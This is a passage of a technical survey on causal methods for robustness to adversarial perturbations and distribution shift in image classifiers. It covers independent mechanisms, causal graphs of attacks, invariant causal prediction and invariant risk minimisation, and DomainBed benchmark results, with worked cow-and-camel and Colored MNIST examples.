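The trade-off has exceptions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a linear classifier with a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees with probability $\zeta$. Both features have normally distributed noise with variance 1, and their means are between 0.5 and 3 in magnitude. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.01$, and trained a second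 classifier on the result. They then compared the two on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label half the time.

When the spurious correlation was moderate, the second classifier improved with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations across a wide range of feature strengths. When the correlation was strong, it improved with them only if the core feature was easier to classify than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations made the classifier worse. There were no consistent gains with $\ell_2$ perturbations.

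A rough calculation helps explain the $\ell_\infty$ conditions. Suppose the core feature averages 1 and the spurious feature 2. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 60% of the time, its average signal is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A perturbation of 0.01 removes 2.5% of that signal but only 1% of the core signal, so the core feature gains in relative value. At 95% agreement, the average spurious signal is 1.8 and loses less than 0.6%, so the spurious feature gains instead.

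The team confirmed the pattern in simulations, including some with standard adversarial training, but not on photographs, where it is hard to measure how easily a classifier can separate each feature. A budget of 0.01 is also only one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, so any gain is probably small. The exceptions still agree with the mixed results of the $\ell_\infty$ ResNets, since adversarial training can help or hurt in unfamiliar scenes depending on the budget and the data.

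### What a causal method has to assume

The two failures share a source in ordinary training, where ERM uses whatever predicts the label, including scenery and patterns too faint for people to see. But a feature can be non-robust without being spurious, or the reverse. The fine pattern of a cow's coat may come from the cow and look the same in every scene, yet be easy for an attacker to reverse. The background colour may be harder to reverse but useless in a new place. A method that keeps only features with a stable relation to the label would drop the background colour and keep the coat pattern.

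Using a causal method for unfamiliar scenes means assuming that some features keep their relation to the label when the scene changes, and that the data or the modeller's knowledge can identify them. Claiming that the method resists attacks as well also requires assuming that an attacker with a limited budget can't reverse the features it keeps, and that the network can compute those features without blind spots or harmful overlap. Nakkiran's black and white images contain only the right feature, and they show how easily the last assumption can fail.

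## The causal account of both failures

The argument for causal classifiers has the same steps for unfamiliar scenes as for adversarial perturbations:

1. A photograph results from several separate mechanisms. One determines which animals live in a place, another what the ground there looks like, and another how the scene turns into pixels.
2. A change of scene or a perturbation alters some of the causes of the photograph and leaves the other mechanisms intact.
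3. A classifier whose predictions depend only on the intact mechanisms keeps working.

Researchers disagree about which mechanisms an attack leaves intact, and about whether anyone can build a classifier that depends only on those.

### Mechanisms that change separately

Schölkopf and colleagues base the first two steps on a principle of independent causal mechanisms. Write $\mathrm{PA}_i$ for the direct causes of a variable $X_i$, which are its "parents" in the causal graph. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per mechanism:

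$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

According to the principle, changing one factor doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, each weather station has an altitude $H$ and an average temperature $T$. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so $P(H)$ differs, but altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, so $P(T \mid H)$ is nearly the same. One could also factor the joint distribution as $P(T)\,P(H \mid T)$, but then both factors would differ between the countries.

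Schölkopf and colleagues' "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few of the causal factors. In the farm and coast example, the factors are $P(L)$ for the place, $P(A \mid L)$ for the animal, $P(B \mid L)$ for the background and $P(X \mid A, B)$ for the photograph. If farmers start grazing cows on the dunes, only $P(A \mid L)$ changes. The backgrounds found on the coast and the appearance of cows stay the same. But the change also affects the probability that a beach picture shows a cow, which ERM has learned from the old pictures.

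The principle is an assumption, and it fails when photographers choose the viewpoint according to the animal, for example by always photographing horses from the side and beetles from above.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that which relations survive a change depends on whether we predict effects from causes or causes from effects. Predicting temperature from altitude is causal prediction, because the input $X$ causes the output $Y$. The relation we need, $P(Y \mid X)$, is the mechanism, so it should survive a change in the inputs. A learned version can still be wrong, because training favours a function that fits well where inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

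Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal prediction. Someone intends to write a 7, the intention produces a hand movement, and the movement produces the image. Here the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

so the relation that a classifier needs also depends on how common each digit is. If 7s become more common, the same ambiguous scrawl is more likely to be a 7. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues therefore suggest learning $P(X \mid Y)$ first and then applying Bayes' rule, which is the idea behind generative classifiers.

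The distinction has a testable consequence. Extra unlabeled inputs should not help causal prediction, because $P(X)$ contains no information about the mechanism $P(Y \mid X)$, but they may help anticausal prediction. The 2012 paper found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies. Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) study the asymmetry further in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*.

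Photographs of animals are anticausal too, at least if the label means the animal that stood in front of the camera.

### Cows and camels

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a classifier has two cues. The animal's apparent shape identifies it correctly 90% of the time. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal 95% of the time in the training pictures. The two cues are independent given the animal.

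For a cow shape on sand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{cow} \mid \text{cow shape, sand}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

so the best answer under the training distribution is "camel". Now let someone choose each background by a coin flip. Both 0.05 and 0.95 become 0.5, the background cancels out, and the probability of a cow rises to 0.90.

Because the background is the more reliable cue in training, a classifier that correctly combines the cues follows the background whenever they conflict. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of pictures in which the background matches the animal.

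| Backgrounds in the test pictures | Both cues | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (95% match) | 95% | 90% |
| Chosen by coin flip (50% match) | 50% | 90% |
| Grass and sand swapped (5% match) | 5% | 90% |

Ignoring the background lowers accuracy by five points when nothing changes, and still lowers it by two points if the match falls from 95% to 92%. The classifier that uses shape alone is more accurate than the one that uses both cues only once the match drops below 90%.

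Shape isn't a perfectly stable predictor either. If 90% of the animals are cows, a cow shape means a cow with probability 0.99 instead of 0.90, and a camel shape means a camel with probability only 0.50. The relation from animal to shape remains stable, as expected in anticausal prediction.

### Three graphs for an attack

Extending this reasoning to adversarial perturbations requires deciding where the perturbation belongs in the graph. Three research groups have given different answers.

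*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) treats the image $X$ as the effect of three causes: the label $Y$, a set of causes $M$ that someone can manipulate, and the remaining causes $Z$. For a handwritten digit, $M$ includes rotation and shifts, and $Z$ includes the writer's style. An attack is an intervention on $M$, chosen to deceive the classifier, that leaves $Y$, $Z$ and the mechanism that combines the three causes intact. In the training data $Y$ may also influence $M$ or share a cause with it, but setting $M$ from outside breaks that link. A classifier that has learned the mechanism could therefore, in principle, work out what the attacker did and still identify the digit. The paper's deep CAMA model aims to do this.

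Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image into content and style, which are independent of each other. Content causes both the image and the label, while style causes only the image. The perturbation is a separate variable $E$ with its own mechanism:

$$E := f_E(X, Y, \theta, U_E)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $U_E$ for randomness, such as the random start in PGD. Setting $E$ to zero gives ordinary photographs. An attack replaces $f_E$ with a function that searches for the worst perturbation of each image.

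In this graph, style and label are unrelated across all photographs but related once the image is known. A dark patch, for example, might come from a dark coat or a shadow, so ruling out a shadow makes a dark coat more likely. Zhang, Gong and colleagues call this association spurious, argue that attacks change it drastically, and say networks are vulnerable to attacks because they rely on it. But a perfect classifier would use the association too. The association depends only on how common dark coats are and how coats and shadows combine in an image, so it stays the same even if shadows become more common.

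Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, draw an arrow from the image to $Y$, and add a hidden confounder $C$ that causes both. Their example is a network that recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges, which are common in pictures of 1s. For a wrong label $y'$, they define an attack as the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$P(Y = y' \mid X = x + \delta) - P(Y = y' \mid do(X = x + \delta))$$

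while the second term keeps the value it had for the unaltered image. The attack can then work only through the part of the association that comes from $C$. To illustrate this, they made images in which a geometric shape determines the category and coloured blocks merely correlate with it. PGD attacks on an ordinary network mostly altered the blocks. An attacker may well exploit a confounder that is present, but Nakkiran's black and white images have no confounder and are still easy to attack.

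### Where the graphs conflict

| | Zhang, Zhang and Li | Zhang, Gong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does setting the image change $Y$? | No | No | Yes |
| Can nuisance factors predict $Y$ across all photographs? | Only if $Y$ and $M$ are linked | No | Yes |
| What does the attacker change? | The manipulable causes $M$ | The mechanism for $E$ | The effect of the confounder |

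The sharpest conflict is over $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, the quantity that Tang and colleagues want a classifier to learn. In the other two graphs, the image has no effect on the label. Painting a camel over a photograph of a cow doesn't change which animal stood there. For the label "cow", $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is then the share of cows in the data, whatever the picture shows, so a classifier that learned it would ignore the picture.

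Part of the conflict comes from different meanings of $Y$. The label causes the image if $Y$ is the animal in front of the camera, but the image causes the label if $Y$ is what an annotator writes after looking at the picture. Tang and colleagues call $Y$ the prediction, but a trained network receives only pixels, so $C$ can affect its output only through them. The two terms in their formula would be equal, and the attacker would have nothing to maximise. The formula makes sense only if the first term describes the actual network and the second describes an ideal classifier.

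The graph of Zhang, Gong and colleagues can't explain both failures as it stands, because it treats style as independent of content. Under that assumption, a background that counts as style can't help to predict the animal, yet the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone did far better than guessing. The graph therefore omits the correlation between background and animal that leads a classifier to misidentify a cow on a beach. Zhang, Gong and colleagues drew the graph from general knowledge because it is so difficult to infer one from data as high-dimensional as images.

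### Whether an attack is an intervention

An adversarial attack fits the formal definition of an intervention, even though the attacker studies the image, the label and the network before choosing a perturbation. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, as when someone hangs a beach backdrop behind every animal, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. A soft intervention gives the variable a new mechanism, which may have new causes as long as the graph contains no loops. Replacing $f_E$ with an attack is a soft intervention. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also lists adversarial robustness among the shifts that interventions can produce.

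But an intervention that depends on the label can do more damage. Swapping grass and sand in every cow and camel picture takes no knowledge of the animal, and leaves the classifier that uses both cues with 5% accuracy. Someone who looks at the animal first can put every cow on sand and every camel on grass, which reduces accuracy to zero. More generally, let an attacker follow a rule $\pi$ that picks a permitted perturbation for each image and label. The worst case over all such rules is

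$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, g(x + \pi(x, y)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(y, g(x+\delta))\Big]$$

which is the formula for adversarial loss. The language of interventions can therefore cover both failures, provided that the set of interventions includes rules of this kind. A guarantee proved only for backdrops does not extend to them.

The attacker's knowledge of the network is a more serious problem for the causal argument. Under the principle of independent mechanisms, the mechanisms carry no information about one another, but the mechanism behind an attack depends on the classifier's exact weights. An attacker facing the shape-only classifier will ignore the background and look for pixel changes that alter the shape the classifier detects. The natural mechanisms are all intact, since cows still produce cow-shaped images. The third step of the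 argument fails because the perturbation disrupts the classifier's calculation of shape from pixels.

### A guarantee for the worst case

For changes of scene the third step has a mathematical basis. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider the prediction of a number $Y$ from features $X$ with a linear function. Suppose that $Y$ has the same relation to a subset $S$ of the features in every environment. Let $\beta_S$ be the best linear predictor that uses only those features. Then

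$$\beta_S \in \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sup_{P^\dagger \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P^\dagger}\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains essentially every distribution in which $Y$ keeps its relation to the features in $S$. No other linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

The cow and camel example shows why. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every possible relation between animal and background, it includes the coin-flip case, where the background carries no information about the animal and no classifier can exceed 90% accuracy. A classifier that uses shape alone achieves 90% under every relation, so its guarantee is the best possible.

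The theorem has three conditions:

- Some set of features has the same relation to the target in all the training environments. Researchers can test this.
- The relation also holds in the new environment. No test on the training data can confirm this, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about unseen environments without an assumption of this type.
- The relation is linear, although they also prove a more general version.

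The direct causes of $Y$ meet the first two conditions if the environments differ only through interventions on other variables. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give a related guarantee, which they credit to Meinshausen. If the data include all the direct causes, the guarantee holds under arbitrarily large interventions on the features.

In photographs, however, the pixels don't cause the animal. A predictor limited to direct causes would have no features to use and could only guess the most common animal. But the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues requires a stable relation, which need not be causal. An effect of the animal, such as its shape, can therefore qualify, but as the example showed, only while the proportions of cows and camels stay the same.

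Even when all the conditions hold, the lowest worst-case error may not be worth having, because the invariant predictor that achieves it can have a higher average error than other predictors. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compared average errors, in a model where one feature is an effect of $Y$ and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the strengths average zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as one trained on all features of the pooled data. Otherwise, it is sure to do better only when the strengths vary enough. A background that usually indicates the right animal is like a feature whose average strength isn't zero.

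*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using every stable feature does not always minimize worst-case error. It gives a condition on the causal graph under which using all of them is optimal. When that condition does not hold, it proposes estimating the worst-case error of each subset of the stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest error.

### What a fully adaptable system must have learned

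Richens and Everitt ask whether a system that copes with many shifts must have learned causal structure, whatever its design. They call such a system an agent, and a classifier counts as one. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable expected score and its own. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value, moving it by a set amount or swapping two of its values.

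They prove that if an agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its choices reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. If its regret is small, its choices reveal an approximate version, with an error roughly proportional to the regret. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find low-regret choices. The results hold for almost all environments in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings and the best decision depends on the distribution. Classification meets the first condition.

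The proof works by finding mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent has to guess "cow" or "camel" without seeing the picture, and with probability $r$ someone replaces the animal with a camel. If 80% of the animals were originally cows, the chance of a cow is $0.8(1-r)$, and the best guess changes from "cow" to "camel" at $r = 0.375$. Anyone who sees the agent switch at that point can work out the 80%. Similar tests on other variables recover the rest of the causal model, including which variables affect which.

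Low regret is a much stronger requirement than good worst-case accuracy. When backgrounds always match, the best classifier scores 100% and one that uses only shape scores 90%, so the latter has a regret of ten points even though its accuracy never falls. The shape-only classifier needs no model of how backgrounds arise, so the theorem doesn't show that a classifier has to learn a causal model to recognise cows on beaches or to resist small perturbations. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would require only part of the causal structure.

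The theorem also implies a limit on what training on observations alone can achieve. An agent must have learned whether labels cause images or images cause labels to adapt to changes in either. It generally can't infer this direction from observations alone, so it needs further assumptions or data from interventions.

### A test on 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt checked whether causal features help in practice. They used 16 tasks with tabular data from several populations, such as predicting income, diabetes or hospital deaths. For each task, they used existing research to sort the features by their likely causal relation to the target. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also affect weight. They then trained about 42,000 models on different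 sets of features and tested them on new populations.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate on both familiar and new populations, within the margin of error. Models with only the clear causes often did little more than predict the most common answer. They also lost at least as much accuracy on new populations as the models with all the features, except in predicting hospital deaths, where they just predicted the most common answer. In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the target, adding these to the causes improved accuracy on new populations. Methods designed to find stable relations, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

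Some features were probably in the wrong group, so Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets for each task. Hardly any beat the full set, and those that did all came from one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of them left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorems, but they conclude that the assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind and that supporters of causal methods should produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed. They mention other researchers' promising results on photographs of wild animals. Nastl and Hardt's own results transfer only partly to images, where the useful features are all effects of the animal and nobody supplies a list of them.

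### Why the causes did not help

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the target, while many of the non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders.

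They also ran a simulation with one causal feature $x$ and several non-causal features $r$:

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

with $s = 1$ in training. If $s$ stayed at 1, the model with all the features did better on the test data. If $s$ changed to −1, the model with only $x$ did better. This confirms the theory for a case that meets its conditions, but the reply concedes much of the practical point. If experts who consult the research can't tell which relations will stay stable, then advice to use the causes is hard to follow. And if a feature counts as properly causal only once its relation has proved stable, the claim that causal features generalise is true by definition.

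*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the result to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. If an unobserved $U$ affects both a cause $X$ and the target $Y$, a change in $P(U)$ can change $P(Y \mid X)$ even though every causal mechanism stays the same. In one of the paper's simulations, $Y$ rose with $X$ within each environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data learned that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. Adding a feature that carried information about $U$ improved predictions in new environments, even though the feature did not cause $Y$.

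For photographs, the hidden confounder could be the place, which the background can help identify. A classifier that uses the background to recognise the kind of place could do better at a new site that resembles some of the training sites. On this account, a classifier that discards everything that varies between environments loses information that would help it adapt.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually aren't enough to identify which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict poorly in the environment where the predictor will be used. Kostin and colleagues study the case where the user also has a few labelled examples from that environment. Causal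 knowledge then supplies $K$ candidate sets of features, and the labelled examples help to choose between the predictors trained on those sets.

For linear prediction, they prove that the choice is reliable if the best candidate's error in the new place is lower than the others' by a margin of at least about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\log K}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples from the new place. This also requires plenty of data from the old places and some limit on how far the inputs have shifted. With a margin ten times smaller, the user needs about ten times as many new examples, and below that number no method can reliably pick the better candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new place is very different. With photographs, the candidates themselves are missing at first, and a method has to find features in the pixels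 before it can ask which of them are stable.

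## Learning what stays the same across environments

The earliest method for picking out stable features works only if someone has already listed the candidates. Later methods use a neural network to find the features and test their stability at the same time.

### Searching for the causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several environments to find the direct causes of a target $Y$. They rely on the fact that a target's relation to its direct causes survives interventions on any other variables. For any set $S$ of features, the hypothesis to test is therefore that a single formula fits every environment $e$:

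$$Y^e = \beta^\top X_S^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F$$

The coefficients $\beta$ and the noise distribution $F$ must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the features in $S$. Invariant causal prediction tests this hypothesis for each subset $S$ of the features and returns the features shared by all subsets for which it does not reject the hypothesis.

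Suppose there are two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, with variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus additional noise of variance 1. With plenty of data, the tests give the following results.

| Features used | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A and B | Result |
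|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Accepted |
| $X_2$ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Accepted |

The last set passes only because nobody has intervened on $X_2$ yet. The two accepted sets have $X_1$ in common, so the method returns $X_1$, the true cause.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every feature the method returns is a real cause. The method returns the features common to all accepted sets. The set of true causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, it must contain every returned feature. The method may still miss causes. With only one environment, for example, the empty set normally passes, so the method returns nothing. Users don't need to know what differed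 between the environments, and Peters and colleagues prove that in some cases a single intervention on one well-placed cause is enough to identify all the causes.

This approach doesn't work on pixels. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but for the 150,528 numbers in an ordinary colour photograph, the number of subsets is 45,314 digits long. Peters and colleagues suggest shortening the search by discarding most features beforehand or limiting the size of the subsets. A shorter search would still fail on pixels, because a pixel that shows a cow's ear in one photograph shows sky in the next, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that causal relations hold between the objects in the scene, so a method for images first has to recover something like those objects.

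### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues split the classifier into two parts. A representation $\Phi$, usually a neural network, turns the image into features, and a final classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \qquad \text{such that} \qquad w \in \underset{\bar{w}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

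where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$.

Suppose two countries each have equal numbers of cows and camels. In the first, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90%. If $\Phi$ encodes only the background, the best classifier for the first country gives a grassy picture an 80% chance of showing a cow, and the best one for the second gives it 90%. No single $w$ is best in both countries, so the constraint rules out this $\Phi$. A representation that encodes the animal's shape can satisfy the constraint. ERM pools the pictures from both countries, which discards the evidence that the correlation between background and animal varies while the correlation between shape and animal does not.

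The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. They replace the strict constraint with a penalty that grows as $w$ gets further from the best classifier for each environment.
2. They measure this by a gradient. The more obvious measure, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier, behaves badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight, so the distance explodes just before the feature disappears.
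3. They fix $w$ at the number 1. Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so $\Phi$ can absorb $w$. If both were free, training could shrink the penalty just by rescaling them.

The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole predictor, and $w$ is a dummy classifier that multiplies its output by 1. The first term is the ordinary ERM loss, which prevents $\Phi$ from becoming a useless constant. The second term penalizes $\Phi$ if multiplying all its outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$, because $\Phi$ then isn't yet right for that environment. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

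### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST in which colour is a strong but unreliable clue to a digit's label. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and then a random 25% of the labels are reversed. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

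A small calculation shows how the penalty works here. Code the labels and colours as −1 and +1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient at $w = 1$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\,Y\big]$$

If the predictor outputs $a$ times the colour, the gradient is $a^2 - 0.6a$ in the first environment and $a^2 - 0.8a$ in the second. The first is zero at $a = 0.6$ and the second at $a = 0.8$, so no nonzero value of $a$ makes both zero. A compromise of $a = 0.7$ gives gradients of +0.07 and −0.07. If the predictor instead outputs 0.5 times the digit's group, the gradient is zero in both environments, because the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in each. The colour predictor with $a = 0.7$ has the lower ordinary loss, 0.51 in total against 0.75, but its penalty outweighs that advantage once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

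The table shows the accuracy of the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour and did far worse than random guessing in the test. IRM's accuracy was about six percentage points below that of a network given the images without colour.

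The comparison gave IRM an advantage, however. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the IRM team tried many random settings for IRM, such as values of $\lambda$, and chose the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. They used arbitrary settings for ERM. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings for each method, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall. But the IRM network that best met its training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero, so someone relying on that objective, without access to the test environment, would have chosen badly.

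### The number of environments

Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, and two environments are enough to expose it. Photographs have many. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs when there are $d$ spurious features. In their model, a label $y = \pm 1$ determines the averages of two groups of features:

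$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c, \; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e, \; \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of the $d$ environmental features $z_e$ varies. The classifier's only input is $x$, a mixture of the two. Unlimited data is assumed from each environment, to separate flaws in the objective from the effects of small samples.

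When $f$ and the representation are linear, the result depends on whether there are more than $d$ environments. If there are, then except in degenerate cases, any useful solution that meets IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If there are $d$ or fewer, and their averages are linearly independent, some solution that meets the constraint uses those features and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM will then select the wrong solution even if the optimisation works perfectly.

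Suppose the background has two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with noise of variance 1. In the first environment, the label shifts greenness by 2 and brightness by 1. In the second, it shifts them by 1 and 2. Each feature has an unstable relation to the label, but their sum shifts by 3 in both environments, so IRM may keep it. In a third environment with shifts of 1 and 1, the sum would shift by only 2, and no other combination of the two features would shift by the same amount in all three environments. If ruling out two features takes three environments, then by the same count a biologist with pictures from ten camera sites could rule out at most nine.

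Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related guarantee for linear representations, but it required more environments as the size of the input grew. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The guarantee proved by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski requires fewer environments, but they also prove that having too few leads to failure.

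If $f$ is non-linear, as it surely is for photographs, more environments may not help at all. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an image's environmental features look like those of a training environment, and otherwise uses all the features, as ERM would. It uses only the invariant features on almost all training images, so the IRM penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a sufficiently different environment, it uses all the features on almost all images, and if the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it gets roughly 97.5% of the images wrong.

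The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that its IRM objective value is nearly the same as the right predictor's. It doesn't prove that training a real network would find it. Still, it removes the main theoretical reason to expect IRM to work in environments unlike the training ones. The paper's only general remedy is to train on environments that cover the range of possible ones, and then ERM should do well too.

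### What the practical penalty misses

The IRMv1 penalty only tests whether rescaling all the outputs would help, not whether the final classifier is the best possible. Kamath and colleagues show that this difference matters even in a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The first bit is the digit's group, which disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second is the colour, which disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the expected loss (half the squared error) of each method's best solution.

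| Colour disagrees with the label | ERM | IRM with the full constraint | IRM with the weaker condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The last column shows the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. It relies on colour even more than ERM does. It outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when the digit points to +1 but the colour to −1. In training, the first output is slightly too high and the second too low. The two errors cancel in the gradient, so the penalty is zero. They would cancel for any rate of disagreement, so the penalty stays zero however many environments are added. IRM would choose the right predictor only if the average rate of disagreement in training were roughly between 29% and 71%, where colour barely predicts the label.

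All three predictors still assign the same labels, because the digit outweighs the colour in each of them, so all three would have a test accuracy of 90%. The damage is to their confidence. The calculation predicts that IRMv1 will have a higher test loss than ERM. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did lose its advantage, but the two methods had about the same test loss.

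Small samples cause another problem, because no correlation is exactly equal across environments in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns the right predictor and changed their error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. When the penalty was enforced strictly, the only acceptable predictor was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

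### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, a co-inventor of IRM, made the choice of settings part of the test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their software, DomainBed, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on seven collections of images. Each collection has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same categories, or the camera-trap sites of Beery and colleagues. DomainBed holds back each environment in turn for testing and trains on the others. Every method gets 20 random choices of settings. The researchers ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

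They compared ways of choosing among the 20 networks. One uses held-back images from the training environments. Another uses images from the test environment, which a real user wouldn't have, so they treated it only as a reference. The table gives average accuracy for four of the training methods. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments, and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to environments with a higher loss.

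| | Seven collections, chosen on training environments | Camera traps, chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 46.4% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

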